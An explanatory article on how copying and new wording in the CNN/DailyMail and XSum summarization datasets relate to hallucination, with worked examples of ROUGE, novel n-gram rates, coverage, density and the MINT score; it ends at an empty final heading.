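# How copying and new wording in summarization datasets affect hallucination: CNN/DailyMail and XSum compared

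## What are CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and what counts as a hallucination?

Automatic summarization turns a document into a shorter text that keeps its main information. Most summarization systems of the past decade are neural networks that learn from news articles, each paired with a short summary by a journalist. The journalist's text is the *reference summary*, and training pushes the model to reproduce it. CNN/DailyMail and XSum are two widely used collections of such pairs, each with more than 200,000 English news stories.

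CNN/DailyMail summaries reuse much of the article's phrasing, and models trained on them copy heavily. XSum summaries are mostly new wording, and models trained on them often add names or dates that the article does not contain. Researchers call such additions hallucinations. The datasets also differ in how their makers built them, which may matter as much as the wording, so this contrast alone does not show that new wording causes hallucination.

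*Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) distinguishes two approaches to summarization. An *extractive* method assembles the summary from passages of the article, usually whole sentences. An *abstractive* method may use words and phrases that are not in the article, as people usually do when they summarize. For example, Hugging Face's documentation of CNN/DailyMail includes a short CNN story about an elderly American woman who died on a cruise ship that docked at Rio de Janeiro. The ship's doctors told police that she had diabetes and hypertension. Earlier in the trip, 86 other passengers had fallen ill. An extractive summary could be the story's first words, "An American woman died aboard a cruise ship". An abstractive summary might be "A passenger with chronic illnesses has died on a voyage during which dozens of others were sick". The words "chronic", "voyage", "dozens" and "sick"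 are not in the story, but all of them follow from it.

The real reference summary falls between the two. One of its two sentences is "The elderly woman suffered from diabetes and hypertension, ship's doctors say". Five words in a row come from the article, and the rest is a rearrangement. Neither sentence mentions that the woman died, presumably because visitors to the web page had already seen the headline. Most news summaries mix copying and rewording in this way. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018) collected 1.3 million summaries from 38 publishers for *NEWSROOM* and found every degree of borrowing among them, so "extractive" and "abstractive" are best understood as the two ends of a scale.

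See and colleagues point out that copying large chunks of the source ensures a basic level of grammar and accuracy, but only abstractive summarization allows paraphrase, generalization and the use of outside knowledge.

### Where the summaries come from

CNN/DailyMail began as a reading test. The CNN and Daily Mail websites show a few short highlight sentences at the top of each article page, and in 2015 a team at Google DeepMind turned these into questions about the articles. According to Hugging Face, the team gathered about 313,000 articles from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and made nearly a million fill-in-the-blank questions. Each question hides one name, which the model has to find in the article. *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network* (2016) gives an example: "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says." The DeepMind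 team also replaced every name with an arbitrary code and reshuffled the codes for each question, so that a model could not answer from prior information about famous people.

A year later Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond*, turned the test into a summarization dataset. They wanted longer summaries than the single sentences in existing abstractive summarization datasets. They changed DeepMind's script slightly to restore all of a story's highlights in their original order and treat each bullet point as one sentence of a summary. This produced 286,817 training pairs, with articles averaging 766 words and summaries averaging 53 words, or between three and four sentences. See and colleagues later put the real names back and counted 287,226 training pairs, and the version that Hugging Face distributes has 287,113.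 These differences rarely matter. More importantly, the highlights accompany a complete article, so the model receives the whole story.

Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) introduced XSum in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* They thought that the existing news datasets favored systems that pick out sentences from the article, and they wanted a dataset on which that strategy would fail. Their task, "extreme summarization", is to write a single sentence that answers the question "What is the article about?" They used online BBC stories, which open with an introductory sentence, typically written by the article's author. BBC pages mark this sentence with its own HTML label, so a script can extract it. Narayan and colleagues used it as the reference summary and the rest of the story as the article. They collected 226,711 stories from 2010 to 2017, on subjects including politics, sport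 and the weather, and set aside 204,045 for training.

Narayan and colleagues also measured both datasets in the same way, treating the CNN and Daily Mail parts separately:

| | CNN | Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 90,266 | 196,961 | 204,045 |
| Words per article | 760.5 | 653.3 | 431.1 |
| Sentences per article | 34.0 | 29.3 | 19.8 |
| Words per summary | 45.7 | 54.7 | 23.3 |
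| Sentences per summary | 3.6 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

More than two-thirds of CNN/DailyMail comes from the Daily Mail. XSum summaries are about half as long as CNN summaries, but XSum articles are also shorter, so the compression ratios are not very different, at about 19 to 1 for XSum, 17 to 1 for CNN and 12 to 1 for the Daily Mail.

The larger difference is that an XSum summary is taken from the original story, and the article is what remains. GEM's *xsum*, the data card of a text generation benchmark, describes the task as predicting the first sentence of an article from the rest. Journalists do not usually repeat in the second sentence what they wrote in the first. In the card's example, about a disease of horse chestnut trees, the article that the model receives begins with "The researchers". The sentence that introduced them as a team of UK scientists is the summary that the model has to produce.

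The gap is often harmless. Another XSum summary reports that a light aircraft killed a man and a child when it made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. The article places the beach south-west of Lisbon and describes the victims as a middle-aged man and a young girl, so readers can infer "Portugal" and "a child". In other stories, the first sentence contains a fact that readers cannot infer from the rest.

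### Faithful and factual

One such story is the standard example of hallucination in summaries. BBC News' 2015 article *Zac Goldsmith chosen as Conservative London mayoral candidate* opens by saying that Goldsmith "will contest the 2016 London mayoral election". The remaining text covers the vote that won him the nomination, the likely Labour rival, Sadiq Khan, and the plans of the then mayor, Boris Johnson. It does not mention 2016, only that Johnson will step down "next year", which does not identify the year for a model that isn't given the article's date.

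Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, gave this article to five models trained on XSum. One of them, built on BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of general text, wrote, "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election." This summary is *faithful* because it contains only what the article states or implies. A faithful summary can paraphrase the article and draw conclusions that the article supports. A summary is unfaithful if any part of it, even a single word, lacks support in the article. These unsupported parts are hallucinations, which Maynez and colleagues classify by where the material comes from.

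An *intrinsic hallucination* misrepresents or wrongly combines information that is in the article. One of the five models wrote of "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions both Khan and a mayor of London, but Khan was a candidate and the mayor was Johnson. Another model called Goldsmith a former mayoral candidate, when the article's main news was that he had just become one.

An *extrinsic hallucination* is content that the article neither states nor implies. A third model, the one See and colleagues designed to copy words from its source, produced "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London". The article mentions UKIP, a Eurosceptic party, because Goldsmith hoped to win over its supporters, but the name Nigel doesn't appear. UKIP's leader at the time was Nigel Farage, and the two names presumably appeared together in the model's training data.

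By the same definition, "2016" in the BBC's own sentence is also an extrinsic hallucination. It seems odd to say that a journalist hallucinated a correct date, but the judgment depends on the article *as the model receives it*, and the year is unsupported only because XSum separates the first sentence from the rest. For reference summaries, "unsupported content" is a better name because it leaves open whether anyone made a mistake.

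The example also shows why we need to separate faithfulness from truth. A statement is *factual* if it is true of the world, whether or not the article contains it. "2016" is factual but not faithful. A summary can also be faithful but not factual, as when it repeats a name that the newspaper got wrong. Intrinsic hallucinations can be true as well. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and, separately, the office of the President of the United States, without connecting them. A journalist who writes "President Obama" in a summary has combined the two in a way the article does not support, but the description is correct. A summary can contain a correct detail and still not be factual as a whole. The fourth model gave the correct year, 2016, in a sentence about the Conservative MP "Zac Goldwin" and his bid to become Labour's candidate, but no such MP existed.

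Researchers disagree about whether a true addition is a fault. Maynez and colleagues hold that it is acceptable if it improves the summary. People use background knowledge when they write summaries, and a sports report, for instance, is better when its writer understands the game. The practical argument for counting every addition as a fault is that someone who reads a summary in place of the article cannot tell a correct addition from an invented one, and a model that produced "2016" by association could as easily have produced "2012". Many papers also use the terms loosely, writing "factual consistency" when they mean agreement with the article, which is faithfulness.

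### How a model learns, and how researchers score it

The usual training method treats supported and unsupported words alike. In the version See and colleagues describe, the network reads the article and then goes through the reference summary one word at a time. At each step it receives the previous word of the reference and assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The *loss*, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the word the journalist used. The loss for the whole summary is the average over its words. If the model gave the right word a probability of one half, the loss at that step is 0.69, and if it gave it one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the reference words more probable.

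Suppose the model is predicting the word after "will contest the" in the Goldsmith summary. The reference has "2016", so the only way to lower the loss is to make "2016" more probable, although the article gives no grounds for it. The loss is calculated the same way for a word that the article does support. Maynez and colleagues point out that this kind of training does not necessarily reward a model for being faithful.

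When the trained model writes its own summary, it has no reference to follow, so it receives its own previous word as input instead. An early error therefore becomes part of the input for everything after it. Once the model has written "UKIP leader Nigel", it has to continue from those words. See and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial summaries at every step (four in their case) and extends each by a word.

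Later systems start from a *pretrained* model, one already trained on a large amount of general text, as BERT was. Training it further on pairs of articles and summaries is called *fine-tuning*, and generally uses the same word-by-word loss.

Researchers mostly judge the output with ROUGE, a family of scores that measure the overlap between a generated summary and the reference summary. Lin introduced it in *ROUGE* (2004) as a cheap substitute for human judges. ROUGE-1 counts the single words the two summaries share, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Lin illustrates the difference with the reference "police killed the gunman". The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one word pair with it, so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score. ROUGE-L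 gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5.

Lin defined ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as recall, the share of the reference's words or word pairs that the generated summary also contains. Later papers usually report F1, which also takes into account how much of the generated summary matches the reference. F1 equals twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the two texts. The BERT-based summary of the Goldsmith story has 11 words and the reference has 16. They share nine words, so ROUGE-1 is 18/27, or 66.7 on a scale of 0 to 100. They share five word pairs out of a combined 25, so ROUGE-2 is 10/25, or 40.0. Seven words appear in the same order in both, which gives a ROUGE-L of 14/27, or 51.9. Maynez and colleagues report the same figures.

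None of these calculations uses the article. Inserting "2016" before "London" in the BERT-based summary makes a faithful sentence unfaithful, yet it raises ROUGE-1 from 66.7 to 71.4 and ROUGE-2 from 40.0 to 53.8. Inserting "2012" instead makes the sentence both unfaithful and false, but ROUGE-1 drops only to 64.3.

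## How is copying measured?

The usual measures of copying compare the words of a summary with the words of its article, unlike ROUGE. Researchers can apply the same measure to a model's output and to the journalists' summaries it was trained on, to find out whether the model copies more than the journalists did. Some measures count single words or short runs of words, and others identify long copied passages.

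### The novel n-gram rate

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words. "The old library" is one 3-gram (a trigram), and it contains two 2-grams (bigrams) and three 1-grams (unigrams). To measure abstractiveness, most researchers report the share of a summary's n-grams that are new, as Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, point out. The formula is:

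novel n-gram rate = 100 × (summary n-grams that do not occur in the article) ÷ (all n-grams in the summary)

Narayan and colleagues used this rate to compare XSum with older datasets. More recently, *Not too long do read* (2025) used it to compare very short summaries of scientific papers written by large language models with those written by humans.

An invented article shows how the calculation works:

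> A fire damaged the old library in Marston on Monday night. Firefighters rescued two people from the roof. The council will reopen the building in May.

Suppose the summary is:

> Firefighters rescued two people from flames in the old library.

If we ignore capital letters and punctuation, the article has 26 words and the summary has 10. The summary therefore contains 10 unigrams, 9 bigrams, 8 trigrams and 7 four-grams.

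| n | n-grams in the summary | Novel n-grams | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | flames | 10.0% |
| 2 | 9 | from flames; flames in; in the | 33.3% |
| 3 | 8 | people from flames; from flames in; flames in the; in the old | 50.0% |
| 4 | 7 | two people from flames; people from flames in; from flames in the; flames in the old; in the old library | 71.4% |

"Flames" is the only new word, but it belongs to two bigrams, three trigrams and four 4-grams. One new word can make up to n n-grams novel, or fewer if it is near the beginning or end of the summary. The other novel n-gram in each of the last three rows occurs where two copied pieces meet, because the article contains both "in" and "the" but never "in the".

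The share of n-grams that are novel rises quickly with n, so a high rate for longer n-grams doesn't mean that most of the words are new. If every fourth word of a summary is new, all of its 4-grams are novel, even though three-quarters of the words come from the article.

Changing the order of copied words also produces novel n-grams. If the summary were the article's second sentence, "Firefighters rescued two people from the roof", the novel n-gram rate would be zero for every n. Moving one word gives "Two firefighters rescued people from the roof". The novel unigram rate is still zero, but two of the six bigrams, three of the five trigrams and three of the four 4-grams are novel. The move also changes the meaning, because in the article two is the number of people on the roof, and the article doesn't give the number of firefighters.

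### Coverage, density and compression

Four rates give only a rough idea of how long the copied passages are. Grusky and colleagues measured the passages directly by dividing each summary into new words and *fragments*, sequences of words that also occur in the article.

The procedure goes through the summary from left to right. At the first word, it finds every place in the article where that word occurs, and from each place it compares the article and the summary word by word until they differ. It records the longest match as a fragment and continues with the summary word that follows it. If a word does not occur in the article, the procedure labels it as new and moves on to the next word. It repeats these steps until the end of the summary.

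In the library example, "firefighters" occurs once in the article and starts a five-word match ending at "from". "Flames" is not in the article. "In" occurs twice, before "Marston" and before "May", but matches only one word each time. "The" occurs four times, and its first occurrence gives the longest match, "the old library". The fragments are therefore 5, 1 and 3 words long. The procedure is called greedy because it takes the longest match at each position without checking whether a shorter one would allow a better match later. Fragments can come from any part of the article, in any order.

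In the three formulas below, |S| is the number of words in the summary, |A| the number in the article, and |f| the number in a fragment. Σ means the sum over all fragments.

coverage = Σ|f| ÷ |S|

density = Σ|f|² ÷ |S|

compression = |A| ÷ |S|

Coverage is the share of summary words that belong to a fragment. Density is the average, over all summary words, of the length of the fragment each word belongs to, with new words counting as zero. The density formula squares fragment lengths because the average is over words. Each word in a five-word fragment adds 5 to the total, so the fragment adds 25. Compression is article length divided by summary length.

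Grusky and colleagues give the example of a 10-word summary with two copied fragments, of 3 and 4 words. Its coverage is (3 + 4) ÷ 10 = 0.7 and its density is (3² + 4²) ÷ 10 = 2.5. If each of the seven copied words were a separate fragment, coverage would still be 0.7, but density would fall to 0.7.

The library summary has a coverage of 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9, a density of (25 + 1 + 9) ÷ 10 = 3.5 and a compression of 26 ÷ 10 = 2.6. The sentence about two firefighters has a coverage of 1 because all seven of its words are in the article. Its density is 3, because the procedure finds fragments of 1, 2 and 4 words, whereas the article's own sentence would have a density of 7. Grusky and colleagues introduced density with such cases in mind, warning that a writer can arrange individual words from an article to convey ideas that are not in it.

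Coverage adds little to the novel unigram rate. Every summary word that occurs in the article belongs to a fragment, even if that fragment is a single word, so coverage is one minus the share of new words. (Read literally, Grusky and colleagues' pseudocode discards one-word matches, which would lower coverage in the library example to 0.8, but their prose description includes them.) Bommasani and Cardie (2020), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Summarization Datasets*, use one minus coverage as a score called abstractivity.

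Density adds information, but it depends on the length of the summary. A summary copied in one piece has a density equal to its number of words, so a 23-word summary, the average length in XSum, cannot score above 23, while a 55-word Daily Mail summary can reach 55. Dividing density by summary length would put it on a scale from 0 to 1. Bommasani and Cardie tried the equivalent and found it uninformative, because dividing by length largely determined the scores. Eight of their ten datasets scored above 0.9 for abstractivity.

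### MINT

Dreyer and colleagues designed MINT ("metric for lexical independence of generated text") to reflect several kinds of copying in a single percentage, partly so that they could combine it with a faithfulness score. A fully copied summary scores 0%, and the score rises as the wording departs from the article.

MINT has five components. Four of them are *n-gram precisions*, p₁ to p₄, the shares of the summary's unigrams, bigrams, trigrams and 4-grams that do occur in the article. Each is one minus the corresponding novel n-gram rate. The fifth comes from the longest common subsequence, the in-order match with gaps that ROUGE-L also uses, but here between the summary and the article. Dividing its length by the length of the summary gives a ratio, lcsr. The score is:

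MINT = 1 − harmonic mean of (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄, lcsr)

The harmonic mean of five numbers is 5 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. It is lower than the ordinary average unless all five are equal, and one very small number lowers it sharply.

For the library summary, the precisions are 9/10, 6/9, 4/8 and 2/7. The longest common subsequence is six words long, consisting of "firefighters rescued two people from" followed by either "in" or "the". It can't include "the old library", because that phrase comes before the rescue in the article and after it in the summary. So lcsr is 0.6. The reciprocals of these five values are 1.11, 1.5, 2, 3.5 and 1.67, for a total of 9.78. The harmonic mean is 5 ÷ 9.78 = 0.511, and MINT is 48.9%.

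Dreyer and colleagues adjust this calculation by smoothing the counts, averaging the number of matches at each length with the numbers for the neighboring lengths. Without smoothing, if a summary shared no 4-gram with its article, the harmonic mean would be zero or undefined, however many shorter phrases the writer had copied. Smoothing lowers the score for the library summary to about 46%.

The common subsequence is included because small edits can hide a long copied passage from n-gram counts. In an example by Dreyer and colleagues, an article reports that a court "reserved its verdict on a batch of pleas which have raised questions". The summary repeats the whole sentence but changes "verdict" to "decision" and "which" to "that". Only 4 of its 12 4-grams still match, yet 13 of its 15 words are in the same order as before. (Dreyer and colleagues print 12.)

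The longest common subsequence is not enough to measure copying without n-grams. *Diverse Beam Search for Increased Novelty in Abstractive Summarization* (2018) considers but rejects a score based only on this subsequence, because such a score ignores the rest of the summary. If a summary consists of two copied passages of equal length in swapped order, the longest common subsequence may contain only one of them. The summary then gets a ratio of one half, the same as a summary in which half the words are new.

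### Choices that change the result

Whoever writes the software has to make several decisions that the formulas don't settle, and papers do not always report them. The first is what counts as a word. If a program splits the text only at spaces, the last word of the library summary is "library." with a full stop. The article has "library" without one, so the word counts as new and the novel unigram rate doubles to 20%. If the program treats the full stop as a separate word, the unigram rate falls to 1 in 11, or 9.1%, because the article also contains full stops. The bigram rate rises to 40%, because "library" does not end a sentence in the article. Mistakes in splitting the text can also add new words. *Point-less* (2019) lists the most frequent new words in a model's summaries, and two of them are angle brackets left over from markers that the software failed to parse.

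Capital letters matter if the program does not convert everything to lowercase. A summary that began with "The old library" would not match "the old library" in the middle of the article's first sentence. The procedure would match "The" to the "The" before "council" and then match "old library" separately, so one three-word fragment would become two shorter ones.

Researchers must also decide whether to *stem* the words, which means removing endings so that "rescue", "rescued" and "rescuing" count as the same word. Without stemming, "rescue" in the summary "Firefighters rescue two people" counts as new if the article uses only other forms, such as "rescued". This choice may affect a large share of the words counted as new, because most of those listed in *Point-less* are verbs, and rephrasing a sentence can change a verb's ending or tense without replacing the verb.

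Programs also differ in how they treat repetition. *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) counts each different n-gram once, while Dreyer and colleagues count every occurrence. In the summary "The fire damaged the library and the roof", only "and" is new. That is one new word in eight (12.5%) if every occurrence counts, or one in six (16.7%) if "the" counts only once. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026) counts a summary word as copied only as many times as it appears in the article. The library article uses "firefighters" once, so a second "firefighters" in the summary would count as new.

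Some measures count words instead of n-grams. *Synthesizing Scientific Summaries* (2024) reports "n-gram abstractiveness", which it calculates from the number of words that lie inside copied n-grams. In the library summary, eight of the ten words lie inside a copied bigram, so the score for n = 2 is 20%, compared with a novel bigram rate of 33.3%. For n = 4, the score is 50% and the novel 4-gram rate is 71.4%.

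Shortening the article can have a larger effect. Many models read only the beginning of an article; the one built by Kryściński and colleagues stops after 400 words or punctuation marks. If a program compares the library summary with only the first sentence of the article, six of the summary's ten words are new instead of one. Dreyer and colleagues measured this effect on Multi-News, a dataset that pairs each summary with several articles on the same event. The same reference summaries had a MINT score of 72.8% when they cut the combined articles to 800 words and 78.2% when they cut them to 500. The full article is the right comparison for studying how journalists write, while the shortened one shows how much of the reference a model could have copied.

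Finally, a dataset's score depends on whether we average the rates for each summary or pool all the words. If one summary has 1 new word in 10 and another has 20 in 50, the average of the two rates is 25%, but pooling the words gives 21 in 60, or 35%. Bommasani and Cardie average the scores of individual summaries, so short summaries count as much as long ones.

These decisions affect published figures. *XL-Sum* (Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2021) reports a novel unigram rate of 13.2% for the reference summaries of CNN/DailyMail, while *Multi-News* (Fabbri, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports 19.5%. Part of the variation comes from the version of the dataset. Kryściński and colleagues report 13.55% for the ordinary text and 14.40% for the version that replaces names with codes, probably because a code counts as one word where a full name would count as two or more, which leaves fewer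 copied words in the total. A difference of a few percentage points between two papers may therefore not reflect a difference in the summaries, and comparisons between datasets are safest when the same program has processed both.

### New wording and unsupported content

Even a perfectly consistent program could not tell whether a summary is faithful. Compare the library summary with another that differs in one word:

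> Firefighters rescued two people from flames in the old library.

> Firefighters rescued two people from floodwater in the old library.

The first is a correct paraphrase, since a fire involves flames. The second contains an extrinsic hallucination, because the article does not mention water. Both have novel n-gram rates of 10%, 33.3%, 50% and 71.4%, a coverage of 0.9, a density of 3.5 and the same MINT score.

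The two summaries must get equal scores because all of these measures depend only on which summary words are identical to which article words. Neither "flames" nor "floodwater" appears in the article, so swapping them changes none of the comparisons. A more elaborate formula based on the same comparisons would also give equal scores, because telling the summaries apart requires knowing what the words mean.

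Low novelty doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. "Two firefighters rescued people from the roof" has no new words, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it attaches the number to the wrong people. Long copied fragments are safer because a complete sentence taken from the article usually keeps its meaning.

High novelty does not necessarily mean good paraphrasing. Kryściński and colleagues inserted a few random words into the output of a model trained on CNN/DailyMail, as a baseline for methods meant to make the model more abstractive. The novel unigram rate rose from 2.47% to 3.12%, while ROUGE-1 fell only from 39.2 to 38.6. Bommasani and Cardie found a similar problem in human summaries. They read ten XSum examples from the most abstractive tenth of the dataset and ten from the least abstractive tenth, and judged half of each group to be low quality. Their reasons included important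 information that was missing from the article, summaries that were too unclear to understand, and summaries that left out the main point. The samples are very small, but abstractivity did not distinguish good summaries from bad ones in them.

Researchers still sometimes treat novelty as evidence of hallucination. Katwe and colleagues divide the share of new wording in a generated summary by the share in its reference and cube the result. If the score for bigrams is above 2, they classify the summary as having a "high hallucination risk". Because the ratio is cubed, a summary exceeds this threshold when its share of new bigrams is only about 26% higher than the reference's. They applied the test to 50 CNN/DailyMail articles summarized by Pegasus, a pretrained model fine-tuned on XSum, and it flagged 22 of the summaries. The test measures only overlap, so it cannot distinguish paraphrases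 from inventions among those 22. It may still help in choosing which summaries a person should check first, since an invented name or number usually adds a new word.

Hasan and colleagues compared XSum with another real dataset, their own XL-Sum, which includes English BBC stories and uses each story's bold introductory paragraph as the summary. Its novel unigram rate is 32.2%, close to XSum's 35.8%, and about 98% of 4-grams are novel in both datasets. Human evaluators read around 250 pairs of articles and summaries from each dataset and looked for information that a reader could not infer from the article. At least one of two evaluators found such information in 37.4% of the XL-Sum summaries and 71.7% of the XSum summaries.

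## How much new wording do the two datasets' summaries contain?

In an average XSum reference summary, more than a third of the words do not occur in the article. In CNN/DailyMail the share is about one in six. Narayan and colleagues calculated these novel n-gram rates on the test sets, the pairs that researchers keep out of training so that they can evaluate models on them:

| Novel n-grams (%) | CNN | Daily Mail | XSum |
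|---|---|---|---|
| Unigrams | 16.75 | 17.03 | 35.76 |
| Bigrams | 54.33 | 53.78 | 83.45 |
| Trigrams | 72.42 | 72.14 | 95.50 |
| 4-grams | 80.37 | 80.28 | 98.49 |

CNN and the Daily Mail have nearly the same rates of novel wording. XSum's rate is 2.1 times theirs for single words, but only about 1.5 times for bigrams and 1.2 times for 4-grams. The ratio shrinks because no rate can exceed 100% and one new word can make up to four 4-grams novel. A summary reworded throughout will therefore have close to 100% novel 4-grams, whether a quarter or half of its words are new.

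The unigram rate is the most informative because it has more room to vary, and because moving or joining the article's own words does not raise it. It also most closely reflects what a model has to learn, since to reproduce an XSum summary, the model must supply more than a third of the words from outside the article.

About 20% of the 4-grams in CNN/DailyMail summaries come from the article, compared with 1.5% in XSum. An average-length Daily Mail summary therefore contains about ten 4-grams from its article, and an average-length XSum summary contains about 0.3, so at least two-thirds of XSum summaries must share no four consecutive words with their article.

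The XSum summary about the plane in Portugal is fairly typical. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2019), in *What is this Article about?*, print it with the full article, so we can check each word. Six of the summary's 21 words are new: "child", "have", "killed", "light", "aircraft" and "Portugal". This means 29% of its unigrams are new, along with 80% of its bigrams, 95% of its trigrams and 100% of its 4-grams. The longest copied fragment is "man and a". Yet the article supports everything in the summary. Readers can infer "child" and "Portugal" from it, "killed" and "light aircraft" paraphrase "died" and "a small recreational plane", and "have" only changes the tense.

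### What the rates mean for a single summary

The bigram rates are much higher than the new words alone can explain. Suppose that new words were scattered at random through a summary, and that any two neighboring words taken from the article were also neighbors there. If p is the novel unigram rate, a bigram would be old only when both its words were old, so the novel bigram rate would be:

1 − (1 − p)²

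This gives 31% for CNN/DailyMail (p = 0.17) and 59% for XSum (p = 0.36), while the measured rates are about 54% and 83%. The remaining 23 to 25 percentage points are bigrams in which both words come from the article but never appear next to each other there. The assumption of random scattering is not critical, because even if the writers had spaced the new words so that each one created two new bigrams, the rates would reach only about 35% and 75%.

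The extra novel bigrams appear when a journalist reorders words, leaves some out, or joins parts of different sentences. One of the CNN/DailyMail summaries that Grusky and colleagues chose as representative begins, "Eight Al Jazeera journalists are named on an Egyptian charge sheet". The article opens with Egyptian authorities serving Al Jazeera with a charge sheet that identifies eight of its staff, "all believed to be journalists". Most of the summary's words are in that opening sentence, but in a different order.

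XSum writers also combine words from the article in new ways more often. By the same calculation, about 69% of the bigrams in CNN/DailyMail summaries consist of two article words, and a third of those are new combinations. In XSum, only 41% consist of two article words, but 60% of those are new combinations.

A second calculation gives a different impression of the gap. Multiplying the novel unigram rate by the average length of a summary gives the number of new words in it:

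- CNN: 45.7 × 0.1675 = 7.7
- Daily Mail: 54.7 × 0.1703 = 9.3
- XSum: 23.3 × 0.3576 = 8.3

XSum's BBC summaries contain no more new words than CNN or Daily Mail summaries, but they use fewer words from the article, about 15 compared with 38 for CNN and 45 for the Daily Mail. An XSum summary is a single sentence, so all eight of its new words are in that sentence, while CNN and Daily Mail highlights average between two and two and a half new words per sentence. A model could come close to a typical highlight by copying text and changing two or three words, but this would not work for a typical XSum sentence.

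### How well would copied sentences do?

Narayan and colleagues also tested how closely a summary made only of article sentences can match the reference. Their first method, LEAD, takes the first three sentences of a CNN article, the first four of a Daily Mail article and the first one of an XSum article. The second, EXT-ORACLE, uses the reference summary to pick the article sentences that give the highest ROUGE score, or the single best sentence for XSum. A real system would not have the reference, but the result is an upper limit for systems that select whole sentences.

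| | LEAD, ROUGE-1 | LEAD, ROUGE-2 | EXT-ORACLE, ROUGE-1 | EXT-ORACLE, ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 29.15 | 11.13 | 50.38 | 28.55 |
| Daily Mail | 40.68 | 18.36 | 55.12 | 30.55 |
| XSum | 16.30 | 1.61 | 29.79 | 8.81 |

Copying sentences from the article works badly on XSum. Even the best sentence in an XSum article scores about the same as the opening sentences of a CNN story, and the article's first sentence shares almost no word pairs with the reference summary.

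LEAD scores depend on where the summarized information appears in the article as well as on wording. CNN and the Daily Mail have nearly the same novel n-gram rates, but their LEAD scores differ by more than 11 points. Sharma, Li and Wang (2019), in *BIGPATENT*, divided articles into quarters and looked for the summary's words in each, ignoring very common words. In CNN/DailyMail, about half of the words were in the first quarter. In XSum, they were spread much more evenly over the first three quarters. The likely reason, given by Brahman, Zhao and colleagues (2022) in *NARRASUM*, is that the sentence that would have been the article's natural lead is used as the summary.

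The oracle is less sensitive to position because its sentences can come from anywhere in the article. But it favors CNN/DailyMail in another way, because it can use several sentences per summary there but only one for XSum.

### Is CNN/DailyMail really an extractive dataset?

About half of the bigrams in CNN/DailyMail's summaries are new, which suggests that journalists did not write them just by pasting sentences together. Even so, Grusky and colleagues found a "strong bias toward extraction" in the dataset, and higher coverage and density than in any other dataset or publisher they examined. Sharma and colleagues call its summaries "near-extractive".

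The reputation is accurate for vocabulary. Grusky and colleagues showed coverage and density only as plots, but *BookSum* (Kryściński, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) reports averages for both datasets. Coverage is 0.85 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.66 for XSum, and density is 3.47 and 1.09. (Sharma and colleagues give densities of 3.8 and 1.2.) Dividing density by coverage gives the length of the fragment that a typical copied word belongs to, which is about four words in CNN/DailyMail and fewer than two in XSum. The CNN/DailyMail fragments are therefore typically phrases, much shorter than the average highlight of about 14 words.

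Another oracle, built by Grusky and colleagues, confirms that the copied pieces are short. It joins all the copied fragments of a reference summary and omits the new words. On CNN/DailyMail it reaches a ROUGE-1 of 93.36, while the best selection of whole sentences scores between 50 and 55. So a system could nearly reproduce these summaries by copying from the article, but it would have to copy phrases rather than whole sentences.

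Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, sorted the reference summary sentences by how a writer could have produced them from the article. In CNN/DailyMail, 1.4% of the sentences are exact copies of an article sentence, 2.1% are a continuous part of one, and 9.3% are an article sentence with words deleted. Another 28% join pieces of two or more article sentences in their original order. The remaining 59% or so could not be produced by cutting and joining in order. The first three kinds total about 13%, and adding the joined sentences brings this to 41%, although Durmus and colleagues write that almost half of the sentences come from deleting words in a single article sentence. In XSum they found no sentences of the first three kinds and under 2% of the joined kind.

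MINT, which combines short and long matches, gives a similar picture. Dreyer and colleagues report 59.6% for the CNN/DailyMail references and 87.8% for XSum.

Other news datasets help to place the two. The New York Times corpus has summaries that library scientists wrote for an archive. For Newsroom, Grusky and colleagues divided the summaries into three nearly equal groups by how extractive they are, and the 2019 paper by Narayan and colleagues gives figures for each:

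| | Novel unigrams (%) | Novel bigrams (%) | Novel 4-grams (%) | LEAD, ROUGE-1 | EXT-ORACLE, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 22.64 | 55.59 | 80.16 | 31.85 | 52.08 |
| Newsroom, all | 18.31 | 46.80 | 62.72 | 33.04 | 57.09 |
| Newsroom, extractive third | 2.65 | 7.25 | 12.42 | 55.87 | 89.63 |
| Newsroom, mixed third | 13.78 | 48.37 | 77.11 | 27.95 | 51.98 |
| Newsroom, abstractive third | 38.25 | 84.36 | 98.28 | 15.44 | 29.85 |

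The extractive third of Newsroom is truly extractive, with more than 90% of bigrams copied. CNN/DailyMail is closer to the mixed third and to the New York Times dataset. Newsroom as a whole has fewer novel bigrams than CNN/DailyMail and a much higher average density, at 9.5. A minority of summaries that copy long passages can raise the average density even when most of the others have low densities, which may explain why these figures seem to contradict the ranking by Grusky and colleagues.

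XSum closely resembles the abstractive third of Newsroom, including in its LEAD and EXT-ORACLE scores. Newsroom's summaries are descriptions that publishers write for search engines and social media, so the articles keep their first sentences, yet LEAD (two sentences in this case) scores only 15.44. Highly abstractive wording can therefore produce a LEAD score as low as XSum's even when the start of the article has not been removed.

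### Why do published figures disagree?

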